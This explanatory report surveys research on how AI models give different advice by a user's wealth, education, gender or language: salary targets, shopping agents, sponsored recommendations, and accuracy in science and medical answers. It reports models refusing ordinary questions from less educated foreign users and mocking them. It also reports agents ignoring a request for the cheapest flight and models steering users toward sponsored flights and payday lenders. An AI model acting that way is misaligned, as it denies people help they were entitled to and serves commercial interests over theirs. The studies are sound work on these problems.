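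Press coverage of this work featured a much more dramatic example. TNW's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model suggested a salary of $280,000 to a woman and $400,000 to a man who sent the same request. The paper did not test o3, and the example was a single pair of answers.

The same researchers also gave the models a standard knowledge test, telling them to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or a refugee. Only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference in accuracy. A developer who tested only knowledge would therefore find almost no sign of bias in models that gave women and refugees lower salary targets.

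*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with 39,150 requests from invented technology workers in India, written in English and in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The workers asked what starting salary or raise to expect, what counteroffer to make, or what to charge a client. When requests differed only in a trait such as caste, religion or disability, the models' figures differed by 20.2% on average. For most of the models, the largest differences were between urban and rural workers.

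That average overstates the prejudice because it counts every difference as positive, whichever group gains, so random differences between answers also raise it. Nair and colleagues therefore also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish. The models with the largest differences, Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2, were the least consistent, and the disadvantaged gender varied from model to model. For many of these users, the differences in advice were closer to random than to a consistent disadvantage.

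Earlier work had shown how much the advice depends on the wording of the request. For *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) sent 98,800 requests to each of four versions of ChatGPT in June 2024. Each request asked for an opening salary offer for a recent graduate joining Google as a programme manager. Half were written as if by the graduate and half as if by the hiring manager.

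When the request came from the graduate, every version recommended more for "he" than for "she", but the gap was only about $1,000, or 1% of the salary. The recommendations differed far more between the graduate's requests and the manager's, by averages ranging from $4,321 in the oldest version to $22,907 in GPT-4. Some difference makes sense, since the manager wants to pay less and the graduate wants to earn more, but it shows that the models had no fixed estimate of what the job was worth.

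Education also mattered more than gender. Naming Harvard raised the recommendation by about $7,100 on average compared with naming no university, while a history degree lowered it by about $12,600 compared with naming no subject. Hogwarts, the school of magic in the Harry Potter books, added about $1,400, more than the University of California, Los Angeles, did. A premium for Harvard is not necessarily unfair, since employers do consider where people studied, but it means that advantages gained before university can carry through into the pay a graduate is told to ask for.

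At the time, people who used ChatGPT without an account got an older model, which recommended a substantially lower opening salary than the newer models did.

The gender gap was about $1,000 in 2024 and as much as $15,915 in 2026, but the studies used different jobs, requests and models, so these figures cannot show a trend. Geiger and colleagues also said that their approach could not determine whether the models they tested were biased in general.

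### From advice to pay

A lower target reduces someone's pay only if they ask for less and the employer would have agreed to more. No field study has yet followed people from AI negotiation advice through to the contracts they signed. Two experiments with AI coaches looked at earlier stages and did not measure pay. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025), participants worked through an assigned scenario, such as requesting a raise, with a specialised coach, ChatGPT or a handbook. *Not My Truce* (2026) examined how users' personalities affect how useful they find such coaching.

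Advice to negotiate seems to help job seekers get better offers. *Pushing the Envelope* (Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, 2025) reports experiments with more than 3,100 job seekers in the American technology industry. Some received a short message encouraging them to negotiate, with figures on how many people do so and how often it works. The message raised the share who negotiated from 53.7% to 61.0%, and the share whose offer improved from 30.3% to 36.8%, so most of the people it persuaded to negotiate seem to have got a better offer as a result.

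The effect was about three times as large for women, although the sample contained too few women to be sure. *Gender Differences in Negotiations and Labor Market Outcomes*, an earlier experiment with business students at Boston University, found the opposite. Telling students about the gender gap in negotiation and what their peers had gained by negotiating changed behaviour particularly among men. Giving everyone the same encouragement may therefore narrow or widen the gap.

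More detailed help had less effect. When Cullen and colleagues offered some job seekers a discount of more than 80% on a personal negotiation coach, few accepted. Many more accepted in a second group, recruited for its interest in coaching, but the offer still had no significant effect on how many people negotiated. Most who accepted would probably have negotiated anyway. If AI advice works similarly, whether an assistant suggests negotiating could matter more than the figure it recommends.

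Negotiating does not always work. In the comparison group, 48.2% of those who negotiated got more. Many job seekers fear that the employer will withdraw the offer, but the UCLA Anderson Review cites research showing that managers do this far less often than candidates believe.

The risk may still be greater for women. The newest field evidence comes from *Negotiation, Employer Demand, and Gender Disparities* (Chotiputsilp, Kim and Van Effenterre, 2026). The researchers hired 493 recruiters to advise a software company on candidates who were negotiating an initial offer of $130,000. They randomly varied whether the candidate had a man's or a woman's name, and whether the counteroffer was within the company's salary range or above it. The recruiters believed the task was real, but no candidate was hired.

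High counteroffers were about $28,000 above the others and raised the salary that recruiters recommended by about $14,600, or roughly 52 cents for each extra dollar requested. The gains were similar for men and women. If the same ratio applied to the jobs in Born and colleagues' second study, and candidates asked for exactly what the models suggested, gaps of $1,594 to $15,915 in the targets would lead to differences of about $830 to $8,300 in yearly pay. People who ignored or adjusted the advice would lose less. No similar calculation is possible for parental leave or shares that someone did not ask for.

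The recruiters treated men and women differently in other ways. After a high counteroffer, they rated men's skills higher, but not women's. When the company had not published its salary range, asking for more raised a man's chance of a recommendation for a senior position by 15.7 percentage points, and a woman's by only 4.7. Women who stayed within the range had a better chance of that recommendation than men who did. High counteroffers also made rejection more likely for everyone. The increase was larger for women, mainly among recruiters who tended to favour men. When the company had published its range, the 11-point gap between men's and women's gains in the chance of a senior recommendation shrank to about 2 points, mostly because men gained less.

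From these results, Chotiputsilp and colleagues calculated the counteroffer that would serve each candidate best. It was about 12% above the initial offer for women and 21% to 30% for men, depending on how much the candidate minded risk. By this calculation, a woman offered $130,000 should ask for roughly $11,600 to $22,500 less than a man with the same offer.

An assistant that gave a woman a lower salary target might therefore be giving her good advice, at least with employers like these. It would also be passing on the employers' prejudice. Without an explanation for the lower target, she could not judge whether the risk of rejection applied to her employer, or decide that the higher salary was worth the risk. The audits do not show that the models took this risk into account, and the large differences between models suggest that they did not share a method for doing so.

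## How assumptions about wealth shape what an AI agent recommends buying

An AI system that recommends a purchase has to judge how much the buyer is willing to spend. An agent, which carries out tasks using other software such as a flight search or the user's email, has more evidence for that judgment. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty*, companies including Amazon, Google and OpenAI have built agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. An agent that reads a user's inbox can learn far more about their finances than they would include in a request for a flight.

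### Thirty-two users called Alex

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with such information. The researchers asked 13 models to recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science, each from a fixed list of 200 options. The flights, from Denver to Chicago, cost $91 to $883, and the insurance plans cost $85 to $1,350 a month. The programmes ranged from a net cost of $61,000 a year to a net payment of $20,000 to the student. Since the prices never changed, an agent could affect what a user paid only by recommending different options.

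The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex, who differed in five traits with two values each:

- finances (wealthy, or living from one payday to the next)
- job (senior, or hourly and entry-level)
- health (with or without a chronic condition)
- recent life events (stable or disrupted)
- neighbourhood (high-income or low-income)

Every combination appeared once, so each of the 16 wealthy users had a poor counterpart who matched them on the other four traits. Each user made 20 requests, one for each pairing of five neutral opening remarks with four goals, such as finding any flight or the cheapest one. Repeating this for 13 ways of giving the agent personal information, three types of purchase and 13 models gives about 325,000 trials (32 × 20 × 13 × 3 × 13). The researchers also ran the agents without any personal information as a baseline.

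In one version of the test, Alex needs to decide soon and asks for a flight. The agent sees the subject lines of ten emails, which are the same for every user. It can ignore them, but suppose it opens "Your Annual Tax Filing". The wealthy Alex's email reports capital gains of $847,000, while the poor Alex's reports wages of $31,400 and a tax credit for low earners. The agent then searches the flights, which appear ten at a time, and submits five recommendations with prices and reasons. Priyanshu and colleagues took the mean price of the five and calculated:

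gap = mean recommended price for the 16 wealthy users − mean recommended price for the 16 poor users

### More expensive recommendations for wealthier users

Eight of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to wealthier users in every type of purchase for which they had enough valid trials. The table shows the gaps for selected models, averaged over the four goals, when the agent could look up all five traits in a stored profile.

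| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | omitted |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

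The largest gap for flights is a quarter of the range between the cheapest and most expensive fares, and the largest gap for insurance is nearly as large a share of its range. The gaps for doctoral programmes look large in dollars, but none in the table exceeds 5% of the range.

Two of the smallest models had small gaps on flights, for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials. GPT-5-nano did so in 87% but hardly used what it found.

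The gap came mostly from more expensive recommendations for wealthy users. Compared with the baseline, personal information raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users. For insurance, it added $172 a month for wealthy users and subtracted only $14 for poor users, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference was largest when users expressed no preference about price or quality. Recommendations for wealthy users then rose about 36 percentile points in the price ranking, while those for poor users barely moved. The agents therefore treated an unknown buyer much like a poor one. Mahajan found the opposite for caste in India, where GPT-4o's default user was relatively privileged.

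### Two emails can be enough

The agents could infer who was wealthy without a profile. The next table shows the flight gap when three of the models could read only some of the emails.

| What the agent could read | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject lines only | −$2 | −$1 | $1 |
| Two emails | $248 | $175 | $68 |
| Four emails | $122 | $129 | $53 |
| All ten emails | $59 | $91 | $23 |
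| Profile instead of emails | $198 | $177 | $107 |

The gap shrank when the model read more emails. With a limit of two, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials, and Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that further emails diluted what it had learned from them. This is likely, because half of the wealthy users had low-paid jobs and half lived in poor neighbourhoods, so their other emails often contradicted their tax returns. Real people's emails are usually more consistent, so the gap between someone who looks rich in every email and someone who looks poor in every email could be wider than in the bottom rows. But a real inbox also contains thousands of messages, most of them unrelated to money, which could dilute the financial information.

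### When the agent overrides a request

It is easiest to judge who got worse advice when users say what they want. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. The $208 gap is the difference between the two groups' averages, although Priyanshu and colleagues describe it in their discussion as the excess over the cheapest fare. The listed fares started at $91, so the agent plainly failed to follow the wealthy users' request.

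Models rarely told wealthy users that they had weighed cost against anything else. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents interpreted "cheapest" relative to what the user could comfortably afford. A price limit in dollars left less room for interpretation and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on the same request, with gaps of $21 and $20. Those gaps are hard to interpret because the agents had to recommend five flights, and a request for the cheapest flight does not determine the other four. Opus had the largest average gap of any model, so most of its steering must have happened when users did not ask for a low price.

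Agents may also have overridden the wishes of poor users who had decided to pay for comfort. Asking for the most comfortable flight raised the prices of the flights recommended to everyone, but poor users were still likely to see cheaper flights than wealthy users who made the same request.

### Who loses when the user states no preference

If the user states no preference, the same gap can mean that the wealthy user overpays or that the poor user misses out. On flights, wealthy users received more direct routes and better cabins. Many would probably welcome these, but someone who only wanted to get to Chicago would pay more for comfort they had not asked for. A wealthy person can usually afford the extra cost, and can choose a cheaper flight if the agent lists one.

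The poor user may lose more with insurance. Wealthier users received plans with broader cover and lower deductibles (the amount patients pay for care before the insurer starts paying). Suppose plan A costs $150 a month with a $7,000 deductible, plan B costs $400 a month with a $1,000 deductible, and, for simplicity, the insurer pays everything above the deductible.

| Total cost in a year | Plan A | Plan B |
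|---|---|---|
| Someone who needs $500 of care | $2,300 | $5,300 |
| Someone who needs $6,000 of care | $7,800 | $5,800 |

The cheaper plan suits the healthy person but costs the ill one $2,000 more over the year. Someone living payday to payday might also put off treatment because they can't pay the deductible. Half of the poor users and half of the wealthy users in the experiment had a chronic condition, so differences in health cannot explain why the wealthy received fuller cover. Compared with the baseline, though, poor users' recommendations hardly changed, and the gap arose mainly because agents found better plans for wealthy users.

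For doctoral programmes, agents tended to recommend higher-ranked universities to wealthy users and fully funded places to poor ones. Shailya and colleagues found a similar difference in prestige for master's courses. But a fully funded place is a good offer for anyone, and a wealthy student who borrows or spends savings on a higher-ranked programme may regret it. The poor student loses out only if the agent left out a higher-ranked programme that would also have funded them.

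Priyanshu and colleagues measured the price and type of the recommendations, not whether users would have been better off with others. No real person bought anything, and each trial consisted of a single request, so users could not object or ask for something cheaper, as most people would if offered a $600 seat. The study also compared only two levels of wealth, which were far apart. The gaps would probably be smaller between people with more ordinary differences in income. The researchers left out 5 of the 39 combinations of model and purchase, all from Gemini models, because fewer than half of the trials contained only real options from the list. In 33 of the remaining 34, the models recommended more expensive options to the wealthy. That consistency across models from four developers is the strongest part of the evidence.

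### How this differs from individual pricing

Priyanshu and colleagues compare the agents' behaviour with surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to decide what to charge. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026) describes it as offering two people the same product at different prices. *Customer data is moving deeper into pricing decisions* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that the term has no agreed definition. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, also applies it to targeted offers.

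Unlike a seller, the agents in the experiment earned nothing from a more expensive flight, and they had not been instructed to sell. The most likely explanation is that the models had learned to associate wealth with expensive tastes. Buyers may also be less wary of their own agent than of a shop.

New laws on individual pricing would probably not apply to such an agent. New Jersey banned the practice for groceries in July 2026 (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). On 12 November, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a broader ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, and the bill was awaiting the mayor's signature on 14 November (Smalley, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, 2026). The city's bill concerns businesses that charge customers different prices for the same product, but an agent that recommends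 a $91 seat to one person and a $601 seat to another does not change the price of either seat.

Individual pricing could in principle reduce inequality if sellers charged rich people more and poor people less. But a seller wants to know how much someone is willing to pay, not how much they have. A poor person who urgently needs a car repair may be willing to pay a lot.

An AI agent could inadvertently reveal to a seller how much a consumer would pay. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), AI agents shopped for headphones on behalf of invented consumers. Some agents received only a description of the person, such as a consultant who travels a lot. Alavi and Nozari had written each description to suggest a particular maximum price, from $50 to $500. Another AI model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the most the consumer would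 pay.

On average, the estimate rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the intended maximum. Removing the personal details from the conversation afterwards lowered this slightly, to 93 cents, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still reflected the kind of buyer it represented. When the agent instead had a dollar budget and instructions to keep it secret, the estimate rose by only 21 cents.

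These consumers had no real budgets, so the second model recovered only what the researchers thought a consultant or a student would spend. It may have succeeded because models share assumptions about both groups. A real student who spends very little on headphones, or a great deal, could therefore face a price based on a stereotype. An agent that shops according to how wealthy a user seems could also help sellers set their prices the same way.

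### Chatbots with something to sell

Advertising gives a company a reason to favour more expensive products. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026 (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask for a Table*). *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models behave when a company's interests conflict with the user's. The models acted as the assistant on a flight booking site, with instructions that suggested, but did not require, favouring certain airlines. They had to choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and a similar one at $500 to $699. The request described the customer as high status, such as a neurosurgeon, or low status, such as a fast food worker.

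On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of high-status customers and 48.6% of low-status ones. Part of this difference may come from the reason for the trip, since most of the high-status customers were travelling for pleasure, for instance to a concert, while the low-status customers had urgent family, work or housing problems. The figures for individual models are less reliable than the average, since Wu and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro's gap as 47 percentage points in one place and 57 in another. Maier and colleagues tested ten open models with the same scenarios and found a gap in the same direction in all of them, but it was statistically significant in only three.

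To separate the user's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues also stated the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this formula to each model's choices:

P(sponsored flight) = σ(α − β × extra cost ÷ user's wealth + γ × commission in dollars)

Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is how much it responds to the user's loss, and γ is how much it responds to the company's gain. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. A model that gives weight to the user's loss will therefore recommend the sponsored flight more often to rich people. This is kinder than recommending it more often to poor people, but neither group benefits, because the cheaper flight was just as good.

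Maier and colleagues found that the user's wealth affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's flight recommendations far more than the commission did. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by only a few. About three quarters of the increase came between $500 and $5,000, the range in which the user becomes able to afford the sponsored ticket. The model was mostly avoiding flights that users could not afford, and wealth made much less difference among users who could afford them.

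Some models push sponsored options more often on poorer users. When customers had already asked to book the cheaper flight, Llama 4 Maverick, told to reason first, still mentioned the sponsored one to 53% of low-status customers and 31% of high-status ones. Qwen3 Next did so with 55% and 31%, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern, mentioning the sponsored flight to 66% of low-status customers and 93% of high-status ones.

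Sponsorship can also harm poorer people when a model treats everyone alike, because some products are aimed at people in trouble. Wu and colleagues told models to promote two payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, if doing so was necessary for the user's benefit. The users had urgent money problems, such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never suggested the lenders, but every other model tested did so in more than 60% of its answers. Participants in a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (2026) also worried that chatbots funded by adverts could direct people who mention debt towards predatory lenders.

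Maier and colleagues report even higher rates, including 200 out of 200 answers for two older OpenAI models. But they counted any answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so an answer warning against such loans would also count. They checked 30 answers and concluded that this rarely happened, but 30 is too few to be sure.

People are more likely to follow sponsored recommendations when a chatbot argues for them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a selection in which a fifth were sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those whom a chatbot tried to persuade. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect. The study did not compare richer and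 poorer people, and choosing a free book involves much less risk than taking out a loan.

These experiments show what could happen if companies let sponsors influence answers. OpenAI and Microsoft state that adverts do not affect their chatbots' answers, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). Adverts may still divide users by income if only the cheaper subscriptions carry them, even without any guess about who is rich. *Monetizing Intelligence* analyses a mathematical model of such a service, where adverts make the cheaper versions worse. In the model, limiting adverts improves those versions directly but also reduces the money available to improve them.

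## When lower-status users receive worse answers

The right salary target or flight depends partly on what the user wants, but many questions have the same correct answer for everyone. Several studies have tested whether models answer these questions less well for people with less education, less money or weaker English.

### The same questions from different people

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short user biography in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024; presented at the AI conference AAAI in January 2026). They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They counted a reply as correct only if the model chose the right option, so a refusal lowered accuracy as much as a mistake did.

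On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when a biography presented the user as less educated or as a non-native English speaker than when there was no biography. Accuracy fell most overall for the user who was both: Alexei, who comes from a Russian village, had little schooling and writes in broken English. Other biographies described Dr Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist, a Texan with little schooling, and an Indian astrophysicist with imperfect English.

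These people differ in much more than education. In a more controlled comparison, Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave an American and an Iranian user two biographies each, with the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
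| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's results show how disadvantages can compound. It scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the educated one, but no lower for the educated Iranian than for the educated American. If the two effects had added up, Claude would have scored about 92% for the less educated Iranian, but it scored 69%. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this comparison. With another set of biographies, it scored 2 to 3 points lower on SciQ for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China.

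On TruthfulQA, Llama did better with all four biographies than with none. On SciQ, its accuracy fell sharply with every biography, and it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text seems to have disrupted its SciQ answers whoever it described. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) also found a general loss of accuracy. Simulated users who learned facts from a personalised model were 10.5% less accurate on average than those who learned from a standard one.

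### Refusals and mockery

Claude refused 3.6% of the questions when it was given no user biography. With a biography, it refused between 3.0% and 3.8% for educated Americans, less educated Americans and educated foreigners, but 10.9% for less educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of questions whoever was asking.

Some refusals referred to the user's biography. When a Russian villager asked on what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that this was unrelated to the villager's interests, such as fishing, cars and folk music, and suggested seeing a doctor. In another reply, it called a question's terminology "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It also refused questions from less educated users from Iran or Russia about nuclear power, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks.

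Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. If the share was the same for less educated foreign users, Claude would have used such language in about 5% of its replies to them. Claude sometimes imitated a rural accent or broken English, even in replies that included the right answer.

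A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Putting the biographies in the user's message may also have contributed, since *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* found that information about a user has a stronger effect there than in the background instructions that a model receives before a conversation.

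### Newer models vary less

All three models are more than two years old, and their developers have replaced them several times. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test that included two generations of Claude. Their users introduced themselves in a sentence, and the models had instructions to answer objectively. On biomedical research questions, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 41% of the time for advanced readers and 31% for beginning readers. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 52% and 51%.

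The improvement from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was even larger for users who described themselves as believing whatever they read. On trivia questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 88% with no description to 49% for these users, and it often lectured them about critical thinking instead of answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy stayed at about 92% with or without the description. But on very difficult science questions, it still scored higher for advanced readers (54%) than for beginning readers (49%).

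### Memory and reading emotions

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested whether facts in a model's memory affect how well it understands emotions. They used a validated psychological test with questions such as what Kevin is most likely to feel when he unexpectedly learns he will be promoted. The options include pride, relief and joy, and joy is correct. The question is about Kevin, so the user's life should make no difference. The researchers also removed nine of the test's 42 questions because human reviewers thought people from different backgrounds might reasonably answer them differently.

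They then wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 people and stored each version in the memory of 15 models. One historian, for example, appears as an Ivy League professor with inherited wealth and as a part-time lecturer who sells blood plasma to pay for library loans. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the seven models whose accuracy differed significantly between the two versions.

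| Model | No memory | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six models scored about 1 to 5 points higher for advantaged users, and Qwen2.5 scored higher for disadvantaged ones. The other eight showed no significant gap: Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 4B, Ministral 8B, Command R and two versions of Phi-4. Even the largest gap in favour of advantaged users was fewer than two of the 33 questions. For several models, adding any user profile to memory lowered scores more than changing the profile from advantaged to disadvantaged. Llama 3.2 lost 20 points with an advantaged user's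 profile and 23 with a disadvantaged user's.

The paper's appendix gives somewhat different figures, in which the gaps for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are no longer significant, while Command R and Ministral also favour advantaged users. The evidence is strongest for the other five models in the table, which favour advantaged users in both sets of results.

It is unclear which details of a disadvantaged user's profile affect the answers. When Fang and colleagues changed only income, schooling or disability, none of the three models they tested showed a significant difference. But two of those models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS, had shown no gap between the full profiles either, so only the result for Llama 4 Maverick is informative. The effect may appear only when a model has many details about a user's life, which would make long-term memory riskier than a single remark about money.

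### Medical advice for the same symptoms

In medicine, a worse answer can do more direct harm. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. They presented each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, kept the clinical details identical, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, an early version of the study, the models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients.

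Models sometimes recommended more care for lower-status patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that covers the same study, notes that the models more often directed homeless patients towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. Unnecessary invasive procedures are also bad care. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found biases linked to income and insurance more often than biases linked to education. In both studies, the models assessed patients rather than advising them, so the results may not apply to advice that patients request themselves.

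A patient's writing style can change the medical advice an AI gives, even if the patient never mentions money. MIT researchers altered the style of thousands of patient notes without changing the clinical facts, then gave the notes to four models, including GPT-4. Typos and extra spaces represented people with limited English or little experience of technology, and hesitant wording represented anxious patients, according to MIT News. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports that the changes led to a 7% to 9% increase in recommendations that patients manage the problem themselves instead of seeking care. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), changes in gender and writing style affected the models' treatment recommendations more than those of human clinicians.

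*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 cases, each in 16 versions, and found no significant bias. Mentioning problems with insurance, transport or getting time off work had no significant effect on how urgently the service told patients to seek care. Race and sex had no significant effect either, but the test was too small to rule one out. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, and the true difference could be anywhere from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 against them.

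Money could still affect the quality of advice indirectly, because people who cannot easily get tests may receive less reliable answers even from a system that treats everyone alike. ChatGPT Health chose the right level of urgency 78% of the time when the request included findings such as laboratory results and blood pressure, and 55% with only symptoms and medical history. The extra findings mostly prevented unnecessary visits to a doctor and did not improve the advice in emergencies.

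*MIRA*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), is the closest test of newer models. They wrote 60 low-risk health questions, on subjects such as age limits for the HPV vaccine, and worded each one in ways that suggested high or low medical knowledge. They also varied the formality and asked in both English and Chinese. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced 21,600 answers. The models almost never avoided a question, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

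But all five models left out more information when the wording suggested low medical knowledge. On a five-point scale of missing information, these answers were 0.12 points worse on average. The choice of model mattered much more, as Llama 3.3 did at least 0.6 points worse than any of the others. Part of the small gap may come from the questions, since the versions that suggested more knowledge gave clearer context. Still, missing information is harder to notice than a refusal.

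### Why the answers get worse

A model may imitate how people write to, or about, someone of low status. Claude's mock accents are the clearest example. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found a milder form in 34 open models. They took real Chinese requests for writing help and translated them into English of varying fluency. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. Each step down on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency lowered overall quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5, while using a model ten times larger raised it by about 0.21 points. Imitation cannot explain all of the drop in quality, because some of the less fluent requests were also less clear about what the user wanted.

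Preference training could have a similar effect. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to repeat misconceptions to people who seem less educated. Consistent with this, GPT-4 and Llama lost accuracy for less educated users mainly on the TruthfulQA questions designed to trigger false answers. But a model that imitates conversations with uneducated people would also repeat their misconceptions, so separating the two explanations would require comparing models before and after preference training.

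Safety training may also teach a model to withhold information from people who might misunderstand or misuse it. This should lead to refusals, whereas imitation should mostly lead to wrong answers. When Claude was given the five biographies of less educated foreigners that have published scores, its accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on average across the two question sets. Its refusal rate for such users rose by about 7 points, so refusals could account for well over half of the fall. GPT-4 refused almost no questions, so its smaller drop in accuracy came from wrong answers.

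A model that seems cautious about a vulnerable user may instead be reacting to an unexpected topic. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 questions where adding a random description of the user had changed whether the model answered correctly. The model replied that it did not know the answer in 868 cases and that the topic did not match the user in 565. It withheld information because of the user's presumed intentions in 229 cases, refused on ethical grounds in 65 and took on the user's identity in 35. Some replies fell into several categories. Many of the users were not of low status, such as a professional swimmer who asked who invented the hovercraft.

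Low-status users could get accurate answers when the topic fit their description. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 49% of biomedical questions correctly for a school pupil with a project on the subject, compared with 45% for a senior expert and 40% when it had no information about the user. Some of the gap between Alexei and Dr Williams may therefore arise because science questions are less expected from a village fisherman. This would still disadvantage people with little schooling, because a model that relies on stereotypes would treat more subjects as unusual for them to ask about.

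### When a simpler answer helps

Simplification cannot explain the multiple-choice results, since the right option is usually no harder to read than a wrong one. It could explain some of the missing information that Xu and colleagues measured. Signs of low medical knowledge made the models' answers less complete, but casual wording alone did not, so the models may have explained less to users who seemed likely to understand less.

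A simpler answer helps when it keeps what the user needs in order to act. If a parent writes in halting English that their two-month-old baby feels hot, a chatbot could reply, "If the temperature is 38°C or more, your baby needs a doctor today." It could also reply, "Fevers are common, so give plenty of milk and see a doctor if you are worried." Both answers are easy to read, but only the first includes the threshold and the deadline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet simplified helpfully on trivia questions. It gave beginning readers plainer language and more examples, and its accuracy was almost the same as when it had no description of the user.

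Shorter answers can also help people who find reading difficult. These readers may be better off without an explanation of how a disease develops. Xu and colleagues count that omission as missing information, so part of the 0.12-point gap could reflect helpful simplification. But the answers to less knowledgeable users also scored 0.08 points worse on practical next steps. That is harder to defend, because people who know little about medicine are the least able to work out those steps for themselves.

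## How small differences in financial advice arise and add up

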